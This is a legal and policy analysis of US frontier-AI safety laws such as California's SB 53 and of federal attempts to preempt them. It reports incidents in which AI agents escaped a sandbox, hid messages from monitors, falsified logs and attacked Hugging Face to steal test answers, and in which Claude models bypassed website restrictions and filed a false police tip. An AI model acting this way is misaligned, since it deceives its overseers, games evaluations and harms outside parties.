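Most leading developers had safety frameworks before any state required them, as California's legislature acknowledged in its findings. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025 to meet SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. The separation matters because SB 53 penalizes developers for violating the framework they publish under it. A company that abandons a promise made elsewhere faces less legal risk, though it could still be liable for a misleading statement about how it manages catastrophic risk.

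SB 53 requires a developer's framework to apply to its "frontier models" and does not mention where their users live, so a framework that covers a model covers it for someone in Texas or Japan too. The net neutrality law, by contrast, protects only customers in California. The framework also covers models that the company uses only internally. The Act imposes no duties on developers for models built with fewer than 10^26 operations, however capable they are.

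The uniformity is weak evidence of California's influence, because developers that already published frameworks might have continued without a law, just as broadband companies that said they had never throttled anyone might have continued not to. SB 53 clearly added a legal duty to follow the framework and a penalty for breaking it. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours light regulation, considers this a sensible place to begin. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that the technology changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up, and that mandatory transparency holds developers to their safety commitments.

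*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the design of SB 53 in similar terms. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own practices, and government bodies then check their claims. Checking has been the weak point so far. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing on 10 August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local.

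Outsiders also cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported. SB 53 exempts the reports from California's public records law, and the state's Office of Emergency Services does not have to start publishing annual anonymized totals until January 2027. New York's equivalent begins in 2028.

### Alleged breaches and the first lawsuit

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that its chief executive, Sam Altman, said was the first to reach the "high" cybersecurity category in the company's Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that at that level the framework required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had not applied them. OpenAI read the framework as requiring those safeguards only for models that could also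 work autonomously for long periods. It told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

This dispute shows a difficulty with laws that enforce a company's own promises. A regulator has to work out what the company meant, and an ambiguous sentence in the framework helps the company. A fixed legal standard would avoid this problem, but legislators would have to write it and update it as models change.

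The Midas Project made a second complaint in September, saying that OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but had not done so when it released its Astra models, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*. Large developers must publish summaries of the assessments they conduct under their frameworks by the time they release the model. This complaint would be easier to test than the first, because anyone can check whether a document contains such a summary.

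No developer appears to have paid a penalty under SB 53. California sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over a hack that the company's agents carried out that summer, but the claims described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) come from older law. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI is a public nuisance because it knowingly developed dangerous models without the necessary safeguards, and that its promises about safety were deceptive. He wants a judge to order changes and make the company give up profits from the practices. SB 53 doesn't rule out such claims, since it says its duties are in addition to those under other laws.

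The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. Bonta says the company answered his subpoenas mainly with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The suit alleges that OpenAI's agents escaped containment more than 80 times (Katz, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*). OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards.

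If these claims succeed, the remedy could cost OpenAI much more than the $1 million maximum per violation under SB 53. The suit does not depend on a frontier-AI statute, so blocking SB 53 would not end it. Other states can bring similar suits. A coalition of 15 states has demanded answers from OpenAI about the hack, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

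### The Hugging Face hack

OpenAI disclosed the hack on 21 July 2026. The company had been testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents exploited a software flaw to get online. Mission Local, drawing on an investigation by the research nonprofits METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents left one another secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 tried to steal the answers to the test by attacking the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

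A state official told the August hearing that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His view holds for three of the law's four categories. Nobody died or was injured, so the categories for stolen weights and loss of control do not apply, even though OpenAI clearly lost control of its agents. This kind of cyberattack can count as a catastrophic risk, but the damage was far below $1 billion.

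The fourth category, deception of the developer, comes much closer to fitting the episode. Agents that falsify their logs are deceiving the company that monitors them. The exemption for evaluations covers only those "designed to elicit this behavior", and OpenAI was testing whether its models could hack, not whether they would hide things from OpenAI. The remaining question is whether the episode demonstrated a "materially increased" catastrophic risk. One could argue that hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company without permission is very good evidence of such risk, or that the agents wanted test answers and did limited harm. The state took the narrower view, and a spokesperson told Mission Local that the law was never meant to force AI companies to report all their cybersecurity incidents.

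That reading is defensible, but it makes the deception category nearly redundant, because a model that deceived its developer and also caused a disaster would already be reportable for the disaster. The category is useful only as an early warning, before anyone has been hurt.

The other two laws would probably have produced the same result, even if they had been in force. New York copied the four categories exactly, and Illinois follows them closely. Their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied to an incident outside the definition. New York's new office may be able to issue rules on what counts as a materially increased risk, which could cover a future case like this one.

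The earlier version of the RAISE Act would very probably have required OpenAI to report the hack, because the agents acted autonomously in ways no user had requested and the company's technical controls failed critically. That version covered both kinds of incident. Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack as well. He wrote that bill and was running for Congress at the time, but a former OpenAI employee and the general counsel of Encode AI, an advocacy group, also thought the bill would have led to better auditing before the summer.

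The public learned about the hack anyway, because OpenAI announced it and let in outside investigators. But the company limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had responded. An Illinois-style yearly audit would not require the company's invitation. It might also cover some of the matters OpenAI excluded, since a company's framework must explain how it handles models that circumvent oversight.

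Mission Local reported that several other incidents also fell outside SB 53. Models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems, and OpenAI's agents had taken over a German website in May.

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed, saying the law should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) linked the request directly to the Hugging Face attack. A company that has just had an embarrassing accident has reasons to look cooperative, and a rule that binds every competitor puts it at less of a disadvantage than one that binds it alone. Still, the request undermines the argument that a broader reporting duty would be unworkable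 for developers.

### Claude's actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a milder set of incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

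In one case in July, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The department's system marked it as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to the Business Times.

None of the three state laws would have required a report of the false tip. It injured no one, and nothing about it suggests a risk on the scale of 50 deaths or $1 billion. Haiku 4.5 also may not count as a frontier model, because Haiku is Anthropic's line of smaller models. SB 53 encourages reports about models below the threshold but does not require them. The incidents in which Claude got around a restriction come closer to the deception category, but avoiding a barrier is not the same as deceiving the developer, and the consequences were small. Even the earlier RAISE Act might not have applied,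 because although Claude acted without a user's request, a spam tip is poor evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Perhaps that is the right outcome for a single false tip, since a state office that received a report of every odd action by every model would soon stop reading them. The case for reporting is stronger when small failures repeat, because a regulator can learn more about a developer's controls from dozens of failures of the same kind than from one dramatic failure. A definition applied to each incident separately will miss that pattern.

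Shorter deadlines would not have reduced the delay either, because California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it has enough facts to believe that one occurred. A company that takes two months to notice an incident has not missed either deadline. The framework is the only part of these laws that addresses detection, since it must describe how the company identifies critical safety incidents.

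### California's 2027 bills

California legislators responded to the summer's incidents with stricter proposals. On 7 December 2026, Senator Josh Becker and Attorney General Bonta presented the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (White 2026, *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*). The bill would require frontier developers to report monthly on their models and on how they divide computing power between safety research and developing new capabilities. Independent evaluators would verify the reports.

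The bill would also limit the computing power that developers may use to make AI systems that improve themselves. It would let the Office of Emergency Services restrict the release of a frontier model and order a company to do more research into the model's risks. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke at the launch, argued that developers are under too much competitive pressure to adopt basic safety practices on their own.

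Bonta is also backing bills that would add reporting duties to SB 53, make developers liable for harm, and ban the sale of sensitive personal data for AI training. His office says it is still monitoring compliance with SB 53. Because the new session begins in earnest on 4 January 2027 under a new governor, Xavier Becerra, Newsom's veto of SB 1047 is a poor guide to what will happen to these bills.

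Becker's bill would change California's relationship with the rest of the country more than SB 53 did. Developers can satisfy SB 53 by publishing documents, which many had already written, and following them. Its limit on computing power would govern how developers train their models, and a developer can't limit a model's training only for California. It would have to accept the limit for all its customers, move the work out of California's reach, or go to court.

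## Federal efforts to stop state AI laws without a statute

As of December 2026, no federal statute requires a frontier developer to publish a safety framework, test a model before releasing it or report an accident. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests some models for dangerous capabilities, but only under voluntary agreements with developers, and it cannot require them to submit a model or delay a release. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first of these agreements in August 2024.

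The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has more power. It enforces section 5 of the FTC Act, a general ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that covers most businesses. Section 5 doesn't require a developer to have a safety plan, but a developer that misleads customers about its safety practices can violate it. In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. CBS News reported that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands.

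The investigation does not exempt developers from SB 53. The FTC is looking for companies that misled people about safety, and California can penalize companies that break the promises in their published frameworks, so both could act against the same developer. States have enforced their own laws against deceptive business practices alongside section 5 for decades. FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson has not simply taken the industry's side, either. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that he questioned the sincerity of companies that ask Washington for safety rules while seeking antitrust exemptions to agree on limits to AI development.

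The administration's campaign against state AI laws began elsewhere, with an order that President Trump signed on 11 December 2025.

### Executive Order 14365

The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) commits the administration to a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Trump justified this by arguing that differing state rules are hard to follow, particularly for start-ups, that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, and that some state laws regulate conduct beyond the state's borders. The concern about start-ups is a weak argument against the frontier-AI laws, which put most of their duties on large developers. The only law Trump singled out was Colorado's, which dealt with discrimination by AI systems.

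Most of the order consists of assignments to federal officials:

| Section | Who must act | Task | Due |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | Create an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 |
| 4 | Commerce secretary | Publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws and refer some of them to the task force | 11 March 2026 |
| 5 | Commerce secretary and all agencies | Deny some broadband money to states on the list, and consider similar conditions on other grants | 11 March 2026 for broadband |
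| 6 | FCC chairman | Open a proceeding on a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list |
| 7 | FTC chairman | Explain when federal law on deception preempts state laws that make models alter truthful outputs | 11 March 2026 |
| 8 | Two White House advisers | Draft a preemption bill for Congress | No date |

Attorney General Pam Bondi set up the task force in January 2026. Trump told it to argue that state laws unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt them, or that they are otherwise unlawful. The Justice Department could already make those arguments, so the task force gave it more lawyers but no new grounds for suing.

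Commerce's list must include, at least, laws that require a model to alter its truthful outputs and laws that may force developers to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. None of the three frontier laws (SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315) requires a model to alter truthful outputs. They are disclosure laws, so federal officials who wanted to list them would most naturally use the second category. Listing a law would not determine whether it is constitutional.

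Section 6 overlaps most with the frontier laws, since a federal reporting and disclosure standard would cover much of what their safety frameworks and incident reports cover. Section 8 bars the advisers from proposing to preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data centres or the state's own use of AI. Frontier safety is not among those exceptions, although Trump left room to add other topics.

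A president's policy is not a law or a treaty, so the Supremacy Clause does not put it above state law. An executive order can override state law only when the president is using a power that Congress or the Constitution gave him. President George W. Bush, for example, told state courts to follow an international court's ruling and review the cases of 51 Mexican nationals whom officials had not informed of their right to consular help. Texas refused, and in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court held that neither the treaties nor Congress had given Bush the power to set aside the state's rules.

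Trump's order cites no statute that lets a president cancel state AI laws. Alan Butler, head of the privacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), made this point within days of the signing, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A defender of the order could accept this, because Trump, unlike the FCC in 2018, did not declare any state law void. He gave instructions to his own officials, required them to act within existing law, and asked his advisers for a bill that would preempt state laws. The order is lawful on those terms, but its effect on the states depends on what each agency can do under its own statute.

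### The FCC and section 253

The FCC had started looking at state AI laws before the order. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told the FCC to consider whether state AI rules interfered with its work under the Communications Act. On 30 September the FCC (2025) announced an inquiry into how it could use section 253 of the Act to speed up the building of wired networks. In paragraph 53 of the notice, it asked whether state or local laws limiting the use of AI were "effectively prohibiting" wired telecommunications services.

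Section 253 is an express preemption clause, which the FCC lacked for its 2018 net neutrality order. It forbids state and local requirements that prohibit a company from providing a telecommunications service, or have that effect, and it orders the FCC to preempt them. FCC Chairman Brendan Carr argued that states and localities might regulate some AI services so heavily that the agency could help, according to Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025). Commissioner Trusty wrote in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* (2025) that the FCC has a duty to step in when state or local interests delay access to networks.

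A workable case under section 253 would need a telecommunications company that uses AI, a state law that restricts that use, and evidence that the restriction keeps the company from offering service. For example, if a state required a human to approve every decision by an automated system, a phone company that filters millions of scam calls a day would have to give up its filters or hire a huge number of reviewers. The company might persuade the FCC that the rule materially limits its service. Trade groups cited this kind of use. INCOMPAS, which represents communications companies, pointed to spam detection, call routing and customer service, and the US Chamber of Commerce pointed to software that manages and repairs networks.

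A win in that case would exempt the phone company's filters from the state's rule, but the rule would still apply to hospitals and banks. The win would also leave SB 53 in place, because requiring OpenAI to publish its thresholds for dangerous capabilities does not stop anyone from carrying phone calls.

The FCC itself seemed unsure of its authority to preempt state AI laws. In a companion proposal on wireless networks, it asked commenters to "provide legal theories" for that authority, as the law firm HWG (2025) noted. The proposal cited section 253 and a provision of section 332 on where companies may put antennas.

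Twenty-two states and the District of Columbia argued in the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025) that AI is an information service under the Act, and that AI companies use the network but do not provide it. Section 253, they said, protects telecommunications services, and the FCC cannot preempt state law on a subject it has no power to regulate, as the D.C. Circuit held in *Mozilla*. The signatories included Utah and Tennessee, and two of the attorneys general were Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* (2026).

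The states also quoted the Sixth Circuit's decision against net neutrality, which said everyone agreed that websites and apps offer information services. The broadband industry won that case, but the ruling now makes it harder for an industry-friendly FCC to assert authority over AI.

Even for laws that do affect telecommunications, the states noted, the FCC has asked since 1997 whether a rule "materially" inhibits companies' ability to compete. The Ninth Circuit has held that the mere possibility of such an effect is not enough. The states overreached when they warned that the FCC's approach could stop a court from disciplining a lawyer for filing a brief full of invented citations. The FCC had asked only about laws that prevent telecommunications service, which cannot sensibly be read to include rules on lawyers' misconduct.

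Spiwak wants a single national framework, but he rates the FCC's chances of preempting state AI laws as "slim to none".

His argument rests partly on the FCC's record with city-owned broadband. Missouri had barred its cities from selling telecommunications services, and the cities asked the FCC to strike down the ban under section 253, which protects the ability of "any entity" to provide service. Most of the commissioners sympathized with the cities, but the commission concluded that it had no such power. The Supreme Court agreed in *Nixon v. Missouri Municipal League* (2004). In 2015 a later commission tried to strike down limits on city broadband in Tennessee and North Carolina, relying on section 706, the 1996 provision on broadband deployment. The Sixth Circuit overturned the order.

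These cases are a little less helpful to the states than they look. The Supreme Court read section 253 narrowly in *Nixon* because a broad reading would have put the federal government between a state and its own cities, which the state creates and controls. SB 53 governs private companies, and a state has no comparable constitutional claim to control them. The simpler and better argument is that section 253 protects telecommunications services, and a frontier model isn't one.

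Spiwak also warns that preempting state AI laws could backfire even if the FCC succeeded. The agency would have to stretch the Act to cover a general-purpose technology, which could vastly expand its powers. A later commission with different politics could then use the same reading to regulate AI companies itself. Much the same thing happened to broadband companies as the FCC's view of Title II changed with each administration.

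**A federal disclosure standard.** Section 6 of Trump's order asks for more than section 253 allows, because the FCC would have to impose reporting duties on AI developers, or at least have the power to do so. The best source of that power may be section 257 of the Act, which concerns barriers facing small businesses that want to offer telecommunications or information services. The FCC relied on that section for the broadband disclosure rule it kept in 2018, and the D.C. Circuit accepted this in *Mozilla*. But the companies in that case ran networks, which the FCC exists to regulate. It would be odd for a provision about small businesses to give the FCC power to set safety disclosures for Google and OpenAI.

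If a court did accept the argument, the states would be in a weak position, because the FCC could use its power over AI disclosure to set a national rule, as the oil-tanker regulators could in *Ray v. Atlantic Richfield*. There is little sign of that happening soon. On 29 November 2026, Broadband Breakfast listed the main federal attempts to override state AI laws as the executive order, a White House legislative framework and a proposed FTC statement.

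### The FTC's theory of deception

Unlike the FCC, the FTC already has statutory power over AI companies. It proposed its policy statement on 1 July 2026, almost four months after the deadline in the order. Commissioners voted 2–0 to ask for public comment, which was due by the end of the month (FTC, 2026).

The reasoning, as the law firm explains in Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026), has four steps:

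1. AI companies lead customers to expect that their systems aim for accurate answers, or at least for whatever the customer asked for.
2. A company that secretly steers the system towards some other goal is therefore deceiving its customers, which violates section 5.
3. A state law may require that kind of steering. The FTC's example is Colorado, where a developer might adjust its system's outputs to avoid liability for discrimination.
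4. A company cannot excuse a federal violation by pointing to a state law, so federal law impliedly preempts the state law to the extent that the two conflict.

The FTC does not count "hallucinations", the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, as deliberate steering. A company may still be liable if it misrepresents how often they occur.

The third step is the weak one. The FTC itself says a company can avoid liability by truthfully telling customers what its system aims to do, as long as it doesn't bury the explanation in its terms of service. Suppose a developer in Colorado changes its system for screening job applicants so that it no longer marks people down for attending a women's college, and tells every employer that buys the system what it changed and why. The developer has complied with state law without deceiving anyone. Complying with both state and federal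 law would be impossible only if the state also prohibited the disclosure, and Colorado does not.

The FTC could fall back on the looser form of conflict preemption, in which a state law obstructs a federal purpose. Arnold & Porter suggests the argument might be that state liability pressures developers to change outputs in many small ways that they cannot easily describe to users, which makes undisclosed distortion more common. This argument is respectable, but it depends on evidence that developers find such changes hard to disclose.

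It also depends on whether correcting for bias is a distortion. The Digital Chamber, an industry group, thinks the FTC misunderstands how companies build these systems. Beaudet, writing for the group, gives the example of facial recognition, which developers have to fine-tune so that it works equally well on black and white faces. That adjustment makes the system more accurate, which a customer who wanted accuracy would welcome.

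BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, points out that a policy statement, the form the FTC chose, is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance. It calls the request for public comment a curious step, but the comments may be useful in court. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), drug makers relied on a passage in which the Food and Drug Administration declared that its labelling rules preempted state lawsuits. The Supreme Court gave the passage no weight, partly because the agency had never asked the states or the public for their views on it. The FTC has now asked for comments, but judges would still decide for themselves what section 5 means, as *Loper Bright* requires, and whether Colorado's law conflicts with it.

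Advocacy groups told the FTC to withdraw the statement. EPIC (2026) argued that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a consumer-protection law and that the FTC has no authority to preempt state laws. EFF (2026), in a joint comment, agreed that the FTC lacks this authority and objected on free-speech grounds to a federal agency judging which AI outputs are accurate enough.

Arnold & Porter notes that even if section 5 preempts laws that force companies to deceive consumers, state rules on transparency and risk management can arguably coexist with truthful disclosure. The frontier laws are rules of this kind. A developer might adopt safeguards under SB 53 that make its model refuse to help design a pathogen, and someone could describe that as steering the model away from what the user asked. But SB 53 also requires the developer to publish its approach to safeguards in its safety framework,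 which provides much of the disclosure that the FTC wants.

### Colorado rewrites its law

Colorado's AI Act is the only state law that changed substantially while federal officials were attacking it, and no court ruled on it. The Act, passed in 2024 as SB 24-205, imposed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on companies that build or use AI for decisions such as who gets a mortgage, a college place or a job interview. Developers had to take care that their systems did not discriminate, even unintentionally.

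xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued on 9 April 2026. The Justice Department (2026) announced on 24 April that it had moved to join the case. Its argument had nothing to do with preemption. It alleged that Colorado had violated the Equal Protection Clause, which limits governments' power to treat people differently by race or sex. In the department's view, a company that must prevent unequal outcomes between groups has to take those characteristics into account, and the Act made this worse by exempting systems designed to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

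Governor Jared Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaces Colorado's AI Act, on 14 May, five weeks after xAI sued. Companies must comply from 1 January 2027, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law relies mainly on giving people notice, and EPIC complained that it drops many important safety and testing requirements.

Colorado had been retreating from its original AI Act for two years before xAI sued. Polis signed the Act with open misgivings and asked legislators to improve it before it took effect. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. By the time of the lawsuit, business groups, the governor and many legislators already wanted a different law, and the approaching June deadline would have forced a decision anyway. The suit and the Justice Department's support for it probably made the old text harder to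 defend.

The rewrite did not end the dispute either. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the FTC's July proposal centred on regulations Colorado had already repealed. The FTC also objected that, under the new law, developers might still be liable when their customers use a system to discriminate. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that enforcement was still suspended in October, when the attorney general was about to hold a hearing on rules for the new law. Colorado therefore gave up much of its original law without ending its dispute with the federal government or getting a ruling that would clarify what other states may do. California's net neutrality law also went unenforced while a case was pending, but California kept the text it had passed.

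Federal lawyers cannot use the equal-protection argument against the frontier-AI laws, because those laws never mention race, sex or discrimination. The lawyers would need a different legal theory.

### The Justice Department and the frontier laws

Minnesota did not back down when the same company, xAI, challenged its law. The state's legislature banned AI "nudification" tools, which produce realistic images of people's intimate parts, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July 2026, five days before the ban took effect, and the Justice Department filed in support of xAI in August (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*).

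The judge refused an emergency order on 31 July because xAI had waited nearly three months after the law was signed. On 4 September he also refused a preliminary injunction, citing the same delay and the lack of irreparable harm, according to the timeline in AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reported that he found the state's interest in protecting the public from sexualized images weighed heavily in its favour.

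xAI has appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the court that decided *Lange* and so the one most open to the idea of a federal policy of nonregulation. But AI Challenge Watch lists only a free-speech claim in the complaint, so the appeal is unlikely to test that idea.

Neither the Justice Department nor any developer appears to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. In 2018, by contrast, the department sued California over its net neutrality law within hours of the governor's signature. SB 53 became law in September 2025, and more than fourteen months later the department has left it alone, despite having a task force whose sole responsibility is to challenge state AI laws.

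Several things probably explain this. The department may be waiting for the New York and Illinois laws, which do not take effect until January 2027. In Colorado and Minnesota it joined cases that xAI had already begun, and no developer has brought a frontier safety case for it to join. Most large developers already published frameworks, and OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53. Without a federal statute, preemption would be hard to argue, which leaves claims about interstate commerce and compelled speech. The department could also lose, and every legislature in the country would then learn from a ruling upholding SB 53 what it could safely copy, as it did from *Bonta* and *James*.

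None of this protects the laws for long if the department changes its mind. It could sue tomorrow.

### A bill withdrawn in Utah

The White House has had more success opposing a Utah bill. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the state's House of Representatives, proposed requiring AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, which are also the main elements of SB 53. The White House called the bill unfixable, and Fiefia withdrew it in 2026 but plans to bring it back in the next session, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026).

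Utah's legislature meets for only 45 days a year and bills die there for many reasons, so this one might have failed even without the intervention. Still, the episode is probably the best guide to how the federal government can stop a frontier-safety law without a statute. A president needs no legal authority to tell legislators of his own party that he dislikes a bill, and no judge will review the message. His opinion carries much less weight in California, New York and Illinois, where Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office.

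It has limits in Republican states too. Utah's attorney general signed the states' filing against the FCC, and at a conference on 1 December 2026 Fiefia was still defending states as laboratories where legislators can try different approaches. He also said that catastrophic risks that cross state lines are a matter for the federal government, a large concession from someone whose bill resembles SB 53.

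### Broadband money as leverage

Section 5 of the order ties state AI laws to BEAD, the federal broadband fund. States with laws on Commerce's list are to lose their "non-deployment" funds, the money left from their share after paying companies to build networks. The administration's 2025 changes to the programme made these funds large by cutting construction costs to roughly half of the total fund. States had hoped to spend the money on things like training and equipment.

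California's share was originally $1.86 billion, of which $1.42 billion went to construction, so this part of the order puts at most about $440 million at risk. That would fund a lot of training, but it is well under 1 percent of the state's annual spending. California received the construction award while SB 53 was in force.

Trump also told every federal agency to consider putting conditions on its discretionary grants. Under such conditions, a state with a disfavoured AI law could keep a grant only by signing a binding agreement not to enforce the law while it receives the money. This could matter more than BEAD in the long run, because a state could have to weigh its AI law against research, transport and policing grants at once.

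The administration first tried this approach on broadband prices. In 2025 Tasha Boerner, a Democrat in California's Assembly, proposed a broadband price law modelled on New York's. She lowered the required speeds under pressure from the industry, then shelved the bill that July. She told Ars Technica that federal officials had warned her office that California could lose its $1.86 billion in BEAD money if the bill passed.

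A threat that large deters a legislator even if it would fail in court. Boerner would have risked the state's whole broadband budget on a lawsuit, for a bill that had not yet helped anyone. When New York was later threatened, it had less reason to back down because its price law was already in force. Condition 50, the later clause against enforcing net neutrality and price rules, is meant to make states back down on laws they have already enacted.

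The Supreme Court lets the federal government attach conditions to the money it gives states, within limits. In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Court upheld a law that withheld 5 percent of highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. It reasoned that the condition was clear, the sum was small enough that states could refuse it, and the drinking age was obviously related to road safety.

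The AI condition is weaker on each point. Congress set the terms of BEAD in 2021 and did not mention AI, so states could not have known of the condition when the programme began. The condition is also only loosely related to broadband. Trump told Commerce to describe how a patchwork of AI rules threatens broadband construction and the growth of AI applications that need fast networks, but it is hard to see how a safety framework published by Anthropic affects the cost of laying fibre in rural California.

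The condition on broadband prices is easier to defend. What a company may charge in a remote county matters a great deal to its decision to build there, and the BEAD statute bars federal officials from regulating broadband rates. The administration reads that bar as a reason to keep states from setting prices through the programme. Opponents can reply that Congress restrained federal officials and said nothing about the states' own laws, much as the Ninth Circuit reasoned about the Communications Act in *Bonta*.

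The threat in the order did not stop the frontier laws. New York and Illinois both enacted theirs after Trump had signed it.

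## Constitutional limits that apply without preemption

A state law that survives preemption can still be unconstitutional, because some constitutional rules bind the states even when the federal government has not acted. The two that most threaten the frontier-AI laws are the dormant Commerce Clause, which protects trade between the states, and the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them.

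### Discrimination and undue burden

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce among the states. Courts have inferred from this power a limit on the states that applies even where Congress has not acted.

The core of the doctrine is a ban on protectionism. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down a New York law that kept out milk bought in other states for less than New York's minimum price. In 1989 it struck down a Connecticut law that made beer companies affirm that their Connecticut prices were no higher than their prices in neighbouring states. Courts almost always strike down laws like these, which shelter local sellers from competition.

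Courts apply a more lenient test, named after *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), to laws that treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike. The challenger must show that the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with the local benefits. In *Pike*, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes inside the state so that the boxes would carry Arizona's name. The company packed them 31 miles away in California and would have had to spend about $200,000 on a new packing plant. The Court held that Arizona's interest in its reputation did not justify that expense.

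Opponents of state regulation also used to argue that a state may not control business beyond its borders, even if it treats local and outside companies equally. This is the obvious argument against a state AI law, and the trade associations made a version of it against SB 822. They dropped the case in 2022 before the claim was decided, so the net neutrality litigation set no precedent on it. In 2023 the Supreme Court greatly weakened the argument.

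### What Pork Producers changed

California's Proposition 12 bans the in-state sale of pork from pigs confined so tightly that they cannot lie down, stand up or turn around. California imports almost all its pork, so most of the compliance cost falls on farms elsewhere. Two farm groups sued. They conceded that the law treats Californian and outside producers alike, but argued that it was invalid because its practical effect was to control farming in other states.

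Justice Neil Gorsuch rejected that rule in the Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). He read the milk and beer cases as being about protectionism, and pointed out that nearly all state laws have some effect in other states. *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, describes the Court as unanimous on this point.

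The justices disagreed about the *Pike* test. Six thought judges could weigh economic costs against benefits such as animal welfare, and five thought the farm groups had plausibly alleged a substantial burden on interstate commerce. The groups needed five justices to accept both points, but only four did, so they lost by five votes to four. A challenger with better evidence of a burden could therefore still win under *Pike*.

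*Pork Producers* also left some territorial limits in place. *State AI Regulation Under the DCC* (2025), from the start-up advocacy group American Innovators Network, notes that states still may not tie in-state prices to prices in other states. It also cites a footnote in which Gorsuch wrote that some laws might exceed a state's territorial authority under the Constitution's general division of power among the states, even if the Commerce Clause allows them. His example was an Illinois corporate takeover law that reached deals between people with no connection to Illinois. According to the Federalist Society, Justice Brett Kavanaugh suggested in a separate opinion that other clauses, including the one that requires states to respect each other's laws, might limit laws like Proposition 12.

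Lower courts still apply these remaining limits. In 2025 the Eighth Circuit upheld an injunction against a Minnesota law limiting price increases on generic drugs, because the law would control the prices of sales that took place entirely outside the state.

### Frameworks, incident reports and audits

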